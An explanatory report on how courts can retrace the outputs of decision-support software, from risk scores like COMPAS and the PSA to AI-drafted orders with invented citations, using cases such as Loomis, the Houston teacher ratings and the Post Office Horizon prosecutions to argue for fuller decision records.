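# Retracing the output of automated decision-support systems in courts, and what follows for automated financial tools

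## What do decision-support systems do in courts, and what does a sound procedure require?

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, a recommendation, a summary or a draft to a person who makes the decision. Courts use them to calculate child support, to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, to find earlier cases and, in the last few years, to summarise documents and draft orders. The judge remains formally responsible for the outcome. Zhang Jun, the president of China's Supreme People's Court, reaffirmed this before the National People's Congress in March 2026, saying that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

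A judge can answer for a decision only to the extent that someone can later establish what the software received, what it did and how its output was used in the decision. This requires a decision record, which keeps the inputs, outputs and human actions for one decision, along with the system's configuration (the model version, instructions, settings and anything else that determines how it runs). Without this record, a party may have to argue against a number whose origin nobody can explain. Lenders, banks and trading firms face the same problem, in some cases under older and stricter record-keeping duties.

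### Three kinds of system

Rule-based software, such as California's child-support calculators, applies rules that people wrote in advance. The user enters each parent's gross income and the deductions the law allows. The program calculates the taxes, or takes a figure for them, and then calculates each parent's net disposable income and the amount of support. California's *Family Code section 3830* allows courts to use such software only if it conforms to standards adopted by the Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts.

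Those standards are set out in the Judicial Council of California's *Rule 5.275. Standards for computer software to assist in determining support* (2026). The Council writes test scenarios, works out the correct amount for each and runs the program on them. On its default settings, the program must come within 1 percent of the correct amount. Certification normally lapses after a year, and until then the maker must promptly report every change to the software. Any printout must show prominently whether the program ran on its default settings. A parent who doubts the figure can repeat the calculation because makers may not restrict sales by profession and a court that buys the software also gets a licence to install a copy for the public.

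A calculator produces a sheet of figures that the other side can check. But two certified programs may differ by as much as $20 when the correct amount is $1,000, so the record should include the program's name and version. The Council will also keep information about changes to a program confidential if its maker asks, so a parent may never learn why last year's version gave a different amount.

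Statistical risk scores also end in a sum, but the numbers in it come from past cases. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed, to help decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. The researchers who built it had about 750,000 usable cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an organisation that supports courts in using the tool. They left out cases with incomplete data, and also cases in which the person had stayed in jail, because someone in jail cannot skip a hearing. The score is therefore based on the behaviour of people judges had chosen to release.

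To turn cases into points, the researchers used logistic regression. If p is the probability that a person misses a hearing, the method fits an equation of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the person (1 for a prior conviction, say, and 0 for none) and each b is a weight that the method estimates from the data. Raising the number e to the power b₁ gives an odds ratio: the factor by which the odds of a missed hearing rise when the first fact is present and the others stay the same. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) quotes the researcher Lowenkamp on the last step, which was to round the odds ratios so that scoring would be easier and the tool would carry over better to new places.

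Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) contains the tool's full scoring tables, which fit on a few pages. The tool uses nine factors to produce three outputs: a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. For example, police arrest a 30-year-old for a non-violent offence. The person has no pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction that brought no jail sentence, and one missed hearing last year. For failure to appear, the conviction adds 1 point and the missed hearing adds 2, and the total of 3 converts to a score of 4. For a new arrest, each adds 1 point, and the total of 2 converts to a score of 2. The person does not receive a violence flag.

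Assessors must use a program to calculate this sum, to avoid human error, but anybody can check it by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025) also requires courts to print the results for all nine factors and the three scores on every report, but not the court entries behind those results. Other scores come with much less information. For example, the vendor of COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts consult at sentencing, keeps its weights secret.

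A language model is an AI system that produces text one token, or small unit of text, at a time. It uses the user's instruction, any attached documents and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The PSA's points fill only a few pages, but a language model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it produced a particular output. The choice of token also usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different wording.

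In United States v. Deleon (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court, had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the victim. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what that phrase ordinarily means. According to the think tank AEI, the wording varied but the core of the answers agreed, and Newsom printed the answers in an appendix to the opinion. This is a better record than exists for most language model outputs.

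Judge Christopher McNall used such a model for more typical work in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case in which taxpayers wanted documents from the British tax authority. He allowed the application in part and added a postscript on the use of AI. According to the passages McGurk quotes in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate, and did no legal research with the tool. Legal Futures reports that he thought the case suited to this approach because it involved no hearing and no finding about anyone's honesty, and the parties had made all their arguments in writing.

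A chat window shows the instruction and the reply, which remain available for as long as somebody keeps them. It does not normally show the exact version of the model, the vendor's standing instructions or the settings that control random sampling.

### What a sound procedure requires

A decision has procedural integrity when the judge reached it by the proper procedure. Legal systems word the requirements differently, but four cover most of them: the parties know the basis of the decision, they can contest it, the person whom the law authorises makes the decision and gives reasons, and a higher court can review the decision and its basis.

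The requirement that parties know the basis for a decision is the first to fail, when the output reaches the judge. A defendant who learns only that the failure-to-appear score was 4 does not know that a missed hearing accounted for two of the three points behind that score. The gap can be wider with a language model, because the parties may never learn of a summary that a judge or clerk generates in chambers.

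The party then loses the chance to answer at the hearing, even if answering would have been easy. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge's second-hand account of a colleague's experiment, in which an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. Any lawyer who had been at that trial would have caught the mistake quickly if shown the summary. A lawyer who sees only the final judgment has to guess that there was a summary, and may find nothing to object to if the invented testimony influenced the judge's view of the facts but doesn't appear in the text.

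The third requirement needs evidence of how the judge went from the output to the decision. A signature on an order shows who is responsible for it, but not whether the judge weighed the output or fell into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. McNall's postscript is better evidence than a signature because it names the tool, the task and the check. However, readers cannot verify the check unless the summaries survive and can be compared with the documents.

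On appeal, the higher court works from the file. If the system's output is not in the file, the appeal judges can review the written reasons but not the material that shaped them. They may then uphold a well-argued decision that rests on factual errors made two steps earlier.

Judges have always relied on material that no party sees, such as law clerks' memos, and nobody demands a record of a conversation in which a clerk changed the judge's mind. This is a reasonable argument against requiring a record of a system's summary if the judge goes back to the evidence and bases the written reasons on it alone. The argument is much weaker if the output itself counts toward the decision, as a risk score does, or if the judge did not repeat the work. A judge can also question a clerk about a doubtful sentence and expect the clerk to remember. And a clerk's mistake affects one case, while a fault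 in a court's software can recur in every case it processes.

### Log, reconstruction, replay and explanation

People who promise that a system is "traceable" may mean any of four things, and the 30-year-old with the PSA score of 4 shows how far apart they are. Suppose that on the day of the missed hearing this person was in another county's jail. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) instructs assessors not to count a hearing that somebody missed while in custody. The assessor overlooked the custody and counted it. The right total was 1 point, which converts to a score of 2. (The new-arrest score would have stayed at 2 either way.)

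A log lists events in chronological order. For example, it may show that an assessor opened the form at 9:14 and the program returned a 4 at 9:21. This establishes when the score was produced and perhaps who requested it, but a log can include every such event and still contain none of the nine answers.

Reconstruction means establishing from retained records what the system received, did and returned, whether or not anyone can still run it. Somebody takes the nine answers, the points tables in force that day and the court entry the assessor used for the missed hearing, and shows how 1 point and 2 points became a 4. The defence then has a date it can compare with the jail's records to find the error.

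In a replay, somebody runs the system again under stated conditions and compares the result with the record. The same nine answers again produce a 4. This match rules out a fault in the arithmetic and a later change to the tables. But it does not help the defendant, because the program repeats the assessor's mistake. A court would be wrong to take the match as proof that the score is correct.

An explanation is an account of why these inputs led to this output. In this case, the conviction added one point and the recent missed hearing added two. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the output. This one is perfectly faithful because the table is the process, but the score it explains should never have existed. If a user asks a language model why it wrote a sentence, the model generates its answer as new text, in the same way it generated the sentence,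 so the answer may not be faithful.

Of the four, only the reconstruction led back to the court entry, and a person still had to compare that entry with a second source. If the court had kept the score but thrown away the answers, a replay and an explanation would also have been impossible.

### How far courts use these tools

Counts of these tools are rough. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* cites 160 AI tools in courts and tribunals internationally, and notes that no one in the Australian state of Victoria uses AI to make judicial decisions.

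The evidence on US federal judges is better because it comes from a survey with a random sample. Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, randomly selected about 29 percent of each group, and emailed those 502 judges in December 2025. Of these, 112 (22.3 percent) answered. Of the respondents, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. AI features in the legal database Westlaw were the most common choice (38.4 percent), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6 percent).

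Judges used the tools most often for legal research (30.0 percent), followed by reviewing documents (15.5 percent). Only 4.5 percent used them to inform decisions, and 1.8 percent (two judges) used them to make decisions. Another two used them to draft orders, opinions or other documents that go into the case file.

Chance alone gives these figures a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Self-selection is a greater concern, because judges who strongly like or dislike AI may have been more likely to reply. It is certain only that 69 of the 502 judges had used a tool. Some answers were also inconsistent, as 51 percent ticked on a later question that they do not use AI in their work, but fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the listed tools. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to support any statement about appeals courts. The twelve tools were all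 chatbots and legal-research products, so the survey does not measure the use of risk scores or calculators.

Judges were more likely to report that others in their chambers used AI for research (39.8 percent) than that they did so themselves. Some wrote that they did not know whether their clerks used it, and a judge who does not know that a model contributed to a memo cannot disclose this in the decision record. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use.

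China has gone much further with software that shows judges similar cases. The duty to look for such cases came first. The Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises guidance that took effect in July 2020 and obliges judges to search when, among other things, the applicable principles are unclear or a court president demands it. Judges start with the Supreme People's Court's own "Guiding Cases" and work down through the court hierarchy, stopping at the first level where they find a match. The judge in charge is responsible for the authenticity and accuracy of the results. Since May 2024, the National Law Review reports, judges must also search an official case database. By the Supreme People's Court Monitor's count, it held 5,216 "reference cases" on 23 December 2025.

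According to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a judge uploads a complaint or hearing record to the software and gets comparable cases back. Depending on the province, the system may also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence or draft the judgment. The Library of Congress reports that precedents in China do not generally bind, and that courts should refer to Guiding Cases but judges are free to consider other kinds of cases or not. The paper's claim that the system makes earlier cases binding on later courts therefore seems too strong.

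The software may still put pressure on judges to conform. In Jiangsu province, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a platform compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. Ferrari and colleagues report that supervisors are alerted when a judge departs from the recommendation of FaXin, a national language model for the courts that dates from 2024. They also report that the system timestamps every action and links it to the judge's performance review, but their only source for these claims is a forthcoming manuscript. The Blavatnik School of Government could not tell from public information whether the national platform will reach every court. Local systems do operate on a large scale. Shenzhen's covers 85 judicial procedures, and the South China Morning Post cites the court's figure of 744 cases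 per judge in 2025, up 249 in a year, though the software may not be the only cause.

If that account of FaXin is right, the court keeps a detailed record for the judge's superiors. Litigants see only the final judgment, not the data or algorithms behind it. When a party cites a Guiding Case, the 2020 guidance requires the court to state in its reasons whether it referred to the case and why. But a party can hardly cite a list of cases against the judge when only the judge has seen it. Repeating the search might not recover the list either, because the official database keeps growing and a different case may appear at the top next year.

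## What has gone wrong when an output could not be retraced?

Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada have dealt with outputs that a party could not trace. The five episodes below involve a sentencing score, teacher ratings, branch accounts and court decisions with invented content. The facts of the fifth episode are still in dispute.

### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

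The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in setting the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

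Loomis saw as much of the record as the judge did, but neither could see how COMPAS turned his answers into scores, because Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether the program compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Access to the formula could also have quickly settled a dispute about gender, which Loomis thought the program counted as a risk factor and the state said it used only to compare each person with others of the same gender.

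Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation. He relied on Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin judges found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had access to the whole report, could check the answers, and could argue from other facts that the scores were wrong.

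That reasoning covers the inputs but not the calculation. In the earlier example, the defendant with a Public Safety Assessment score of 4 could find the overlooked jail stay and use the published tables to show that the correct score was 2. If one of Loomis's 12 arrests had been a clerical error, he could have pointed it out, but he could not have shown how much, if at all, it raised his score. If all 21 answers had been right but the program had a fault, he could not have detected it.

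Loomis also argued that a score based on groups denied him an individualized sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's own corrections department had explained that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. But the court thought a score could add useful information if the trial judge weighed it with everything else. It also rejected his objection to the use of gender, because it thought that including gender made the scores more accurate and Loomis had not proved that the trial judge relied on gender.

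The appeal failed because the trial judge stated, at a hearing after the sentencing, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had never mentioned COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the trial judge had given the score little or no weight.

The judge's later account of the decision is weak evidence. In the sentencing transcript, the only record from that day, the judge names the risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. The judge may have been sincere later, but nobody can check a person's account of what they would have done without a number they had already seen. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, the appeal court could have compared it with the final sentence.

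The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing on conditions. Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must carry a written notice of the limits on its use: a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision in the community. The notice must also give these cautions:

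- Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

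The trial judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

These warnings give a judge reason to be wary of every COMPAS score, but no way to tell whether a particular score of 9 should have been a 6. The research before the court did not help much either. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general reoffending scale reached the conventional accuracy threshold of 0.70 but the violence scale did not.

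Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe permission to file a brief, and the justices then got few answers when they repeatedly asked both sides how the tool works. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so that an appeal court has something to review. Without such a record, Roggensack's distinction between considering and relying on COMPAS would be hard to enforce.

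### Ratings that teachers could not recalculate

In 2017, a federal court in Texas reached the opposite conclusion about another secret formula. This was an employment case, and the score went to a school district rather than a judge.

From 2011 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program belonging to the software company SAS. The program compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the average growth across the state. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

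Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below" average. For example, a teacher whose students fell 3.0 points short, with a standard error of 1.50, had an index of exactly −2 and was in the second-lowest category. If the standard error had been 1.49, the index would have been −2.01 and the teacher would have been in the lowest category. Rothstein, an expert for the teachers, noted that there is no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

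In 2012 the district made low value-added data a ground for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it reported that between 20 and 25 percent of teachers rated ineffective left each year. The union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted reassignment before any termination proceedings, so their scores were never tested at a hearing.

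Nine teachers and their union sued. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith wrote that teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to them and the share of each student's teaching they were responsible for. They did not get the formula or the test data for the other students in the comparison. The district did not have the formula either, and it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone to do so. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

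The district also acknowledged that mistakes could happen but would not correct them promptly. It had told teachers that changing one person's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores. Smith pointed out that one score could be right only if all the others were, so no teacher, including one facing dismissal, could verify their own score without the data behind everyone else's.

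The nearest precedent was Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests showed traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they wanted to have the samples tested independently, the samples no longer existed. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked in general and could cross-examine its director, but the appeals court found the process unfair because they could not check their own results. Smith applied the same rule to the teachers and let their procedural claim proceed. He reasoned that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that if a public body based high-stakes decisions on secret algorithms that did not allow due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy.

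The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that EVAAS was so unreliable that no rational employer would use it, but a government can easily pass the constitutional test of rationality, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith treated the procedural claim separately. For that claim, a score was "accurate" if SAS had calculated it correctly, by its own method, from the right data and with properly working software, whether or not the method measured good teaching. A teacher could therefore have the right to check the calculation even if the method was lawful.

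Smith only refused to dismiss the claim before trial, and no trial followed. Education Week (2017) reported that the case settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, announced that the settlement ended the firing of Houston teachers based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

Both formulas were secret, so secrecy alone can't explain why Loomis lost and the teachers did not. One difference is how much the score mattered to the decision. The Wisconsin court accepted a judge's word that the COMPAS score had changed nothing. Houston's lawyers similarly argued that EVAAS was only one factor, which a hearing officer could disregard, but the district's written policies contradicted them and Smith did not believe it. Loomis could also check his 21 answers, whereas the teachers could not see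 most of the data behind their scores. The Wisconsin court started from Gardner, which is about seeing the information a judge used, while Smith started from Banks, which is about testing it. A court that applied Banks to COMPAS would have had to ask whether Loomis could recalculate his score, and he plainly could not.

### Accounts that courts presumed correct

Horizon, the accounting system that the UK's state-owned Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, supplied evidence rather than advice. The technology company Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who manage most branches, had to cover any shortfalls that appeared in their accounts. The Post Office could also prosecute them itself, and between 2000 and 2014 it prosecuted more than 700 people in cases involving Horizon figures.

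Jo Hamilton ran the branch in South Warnborough, Hampshire. Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. A shortfall is the difference between what a branch holds and what the software calculates it should hold, so a software fault can create one when nobody has taken anything.

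Fujitsu had records that could help to tell the two apart. It kept an archive of the transactions behind each branch's accounts, and the Post Office could request extracts from it. Fujitsu also kept records of known faults. Subpostmasters could not search either. They had the reports their branch terminal could produce, which often did not contain enough information to show where a discrepancy came from.

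In Bates v Post Office (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal then quashed 39 convictions in Hamilton v Post Office (2021). For many of the appellants, the judges found no sign that the Post Office had obtained the archived transaction data at the time of the prosecution, and no proof of an actual loss rather than a shortage generated by Horizon. They held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible. Three other appellants lost because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the cases against them.

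In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had known of bugs and had not mentioned them. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people it had convicted. The advice came out only during the appeals, more than seven years later.

English law made this easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal. It argued that compliance was getting harder as systems became more complex, and that most errors were either obvious or came from the data people had entered. After the repeal, the courts returned to an older presumption that machines worked properly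 unless there was evidence that they did not.

In theory this presumption is weak, because once the defence produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. But the best evidence of a fault is usually in the supplier's records, and defendants who can't yet say what went wrong will struggle to persuade a court that they need those records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, disputed Horizon's figures at her trial in 2010, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

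The argument for some presumption of reliability is practical. Nearly every criminal case now includes computer records, and courts could not function if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone and till. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several lawyers and computer scientists proposed a middle course to the Ministry of Justice. The party relying on a system would first disclose the system's known faults and its records of errors and changes. That party would have to prove the system reliable only if these disclosures gave reason for doubt.

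Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024 but did not change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it between January and April 2025. The ministry planned to exclude routine material, such as text messages and breath-test readings, from any new rule. The rule would then focus on software like Horizon, which calculates the fact that the prosecution has to prove.

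For the subpostmasters, a full record of each case would have included the archived transactions, the known faults at that date and any remote changes to the branch's accounts. The defence could have used it to question the Post Office's witnesses about specifics, and prosecutors who read it first might have dropped many of the cases. It would not have cleared everyone automatically, since some faults leave few traces.

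### Orders that the judges had to withdraw

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed fake quotes to defendants. Both judges admitted that their staff had used generative AI.

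A law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' union against state officials. In a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who forwarded it to the Senate, Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk had used the tool to compile publicly available information from the case file and had entered nothing confidential. He added that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review and a citation check, but this early draft had been through neither when it was entered on the docket, the court's official list of filings, on 20 July.

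The defendants then filed an unopposed motion asking the judge to clarify or correct the order. On 23 July the court granted the motion in a short docket entry, removed the first order and replaced it with a corrected one. It also changed the entry for 20 July to show that a new order had replaced the original. In another order, on 1 August, Wingate called the errors "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, rather than an error in the core legal reasoning.

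Wingate removed the flawed order from public view so that nobody would cite it, and he declined to put it back. But the clerk's office will keep a copy for as long as the retention rules require, and one of the parties had attached the order to a later motion. Anyone reconstructing the episode therefore has the dates and can compare the two orders line by line.

The letter contains much less about the use of AI. Wingate named the tool and the general task. He did not mention the clerk's instructions, the text Perplexity returned, or whether anyone had kept either. He also did not say which sentences of the order came from the tool. Perplexity may have invented the quotes or garbled real ones, or the clerk may have introduced some of the errors while editing. These possibilities call for different precautions, but the published record does not show what happened. Nor did Wingate say whether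 he had read the draft before it went out.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had a similar problem with an opinion he issued on 30 June in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July a defence lawyer wrote to him listing errors in it, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In his own letter he explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

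Lawyers caught the errors in both cases without a log, because they knew the case and could look up the quotations. Keeping the chat history would not have prevented either ruling from being issued, but it would have helped the judges find out afterwards what had happened and decide what to change. It might also have shown whether the same clerk or intern had used the tool in other cases where no lawyer noticed a mistake.

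The judges changed their review procedures. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Neals put his ban on AI drafting by clerks and interns in writing and added several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Printing the cases would expose an invented precedent, but a reviewer has to check the case file to catch an invented witness or a fake quote from a defendant. Neither judge announced a rule for keeping prompts and outputs, although federal interim guidance that month had suggested that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

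### A judgment with cases nobody can find

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited cases that did not exist. The judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case involving the businessman Robert Giroux. The defendants have appealed. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that they allege the judge cited fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions, and that nobody has confirmed the use of AI.

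Other allegations have weaker sources. In *Le juge aurait utilisé l'IA*, from the radio station 98.5 FM, a lawyer commenting on the case said the judgment was about 200 pages long and claimed that it contains matters nobody had argued at trial. *AI can't be trusted for decision-making in the courtroom* (Charbonneau, 2026), a local opinion column, also alleges that the judgment quotes testimony no witness gave. The appeal court can check both claims by comparing the judgment with the trial transcript.

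It can check the citations even more easily, by looking them up. But the text of the judgment doesn't show how they got there. A judge might copy a false citation from a party's written argument, a clerk's memo, or an AI tool. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that as early as 2024 several of the court's judges were already using such tools personally, without institutional oversight. If a judge uses a private account, the court has no copy of the exchange. Canadian law also protects the secrecy of judges' deliberations, so the parties can't simply demand the drafts.

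A second Quebec case, about an arbitration, shows why the origin of a false citation can matter legally. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed a $1.225 million claim by a care provider and an industry association against the public health agency because they had filed it too late. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the arbitrator cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that do not exist in the analysis section, as well as a real decision that did not support the point.

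Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) reports that Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court annulled the award. He found that the arbitrator had relied on AI-generated reasons and so had given up the task of deciding, which the parties had entrusted to him personally. A Quebec court can annul an award for this kind of procedural failure, but not for an error of law.

A comment under the article, signed with the arbitrator's name, disputes this. Its writer claims to have written the whole award alone and to have completed the reasoning before the references were added. If that is true, the false references were a bad addition to a decision a person had already made, whereas if Sheehan is right, there was no such decision. The finished award looks the same either way. The arbitrator's dated drafts and a log of the AI tool could have shown whether the reasoning came first, and a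 court could then have based its ruling on more than an inference from the fake citations.

The appeal in the Giroux case may raise the same problem on a larger scale. If the citations are false, the appeal judges can strike them out and ask whether the judgment stands without them. But they may also have to decide whether to trust the findings of fact in the rest of those 200 pages, and they can't tell who or what wrote a passage that reads normally. Months after the report in La Presse, Quebec's courts adopted guidelines that hold judges fully responsible for every reference they cite, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*.

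### Four different failures

Secrecy was the problem in Loomis and Houston. Northpointe and SAS could presumably have explained every score, so more logging would not have helped the people affected, who needed access to the formulas. A court can order disclosure, perhaps only to an independent expert who must keep the formula confidential. If the company refuses, a public body can stop using the score, as Smith suggested. The Wisconsin warnings are a much weaker remedy because the formula stays secret and the score stays in use.

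In the Horizon cases, the Post Office prosecuted people without consulting records that its own supplier held. A rule requiring prosecutors to obtain the underlying data and the list of known faults before bringing a charge, and to give both to the defence, would have made much more difference than keeping the records longer. Instead, the law presumed that computers worked correctly, so as long as nobody looked at the records, there was no evidence of a fault and no legal reason to doubt the figures.

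Wingate's chambers had a review procedure, but the draft went onto the docket without it. His new rule adds another reviewer, but a busy office can just as easily skip both reviews. A firmer safeguard would be a docketing system that blocks an order from being filed until a named person has recorded the review. The record would also be evidence that the review took place, though not that the reviewer did it well.

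The last failure is a missing record. It may affect both the American orders and the Quebec judgment, since nobody has publicly confirmed that the instructions and the AI's replies still exist or, in Quebec, that they ever did. Courts can address the other three failures later, though imperfectly. Britain's Court of Appeal, for example, quashed convictions more than a decade old once the Post Office's records came out. But a clerk can't produce a chat that the software has already deleted, even if a court orders it, so a court that wants to retrace an output has to decide what to keep before anyone uses the system.

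## What must be recorded so that an output can be reconstructed?

Some of the facts needed to reconstruct an output arise when a court buys its software, others when a technician sets it up, and others during the few seconds the system runs. Most are lost unless somebody saves them, because vendors replace model versions, publishers update legal databases, and staff close chat windows.

### From the purchase to the judgment

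Suppose a court buys an assistant built on a language model. A clerk gives it a question and the documents in a case. The assistant searches a database of statutes and judgments, passes the most relevant passages to the model, and returns a short memo.

When a court buys the software, it should record what task the software is for, how it tested the software on that task, and which faults the vendor disclosed. It should also keep the contract, because that determines which logs the vendor keeps, for how long, and whether the court can demand them. The model version, standing instructions, legal database edition and random sampling settings are chosen at setup and stay the same for many cases, so the court can save each configuration once, number it, and cite the number in every decision record. For each use, the court should add the documents, the question, the passages retrieved and the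 output. It should then record how the clerk edited the memo, who checked it, and whether the judge relied on it.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a framework for such records, called reviewability, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They treat automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts that starts before the decision and continues after it, so explaining the model alone leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what to record at each stage. They want records of what actually happened. In Judge Wingate's chambers, a copy of the review rules would not have been enough, because it would have suggested a citation check that never took place.

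Much of the material is outside the court's control. The assistant's vendor may rent the model from one company and license the legal database from another, and each company holds only its own part of the record. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose tracing where data in such chains came from, who handled it, what each system did with it and what the result then affected. They argue that people usually lose track of data when it passes from one piece of software or organisation to another. For example, a reading from a faulty sensor can cause disruption several systems away, where nobody connects the disruption to the sensor.

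In a court, the error might start with a publisher that loads an outdated statute, while the clerk sees only a wrong memo. With provenance records, a reviewer could trace the error to the publisher and find every other memo that used the same text. The records could also show that the clerk was not at fault. It is less certain how often such records fail in practice. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that earlier work sets out what organisations should be able to trace, but does not map where provenance breaks down in a very large recommender system in operation.

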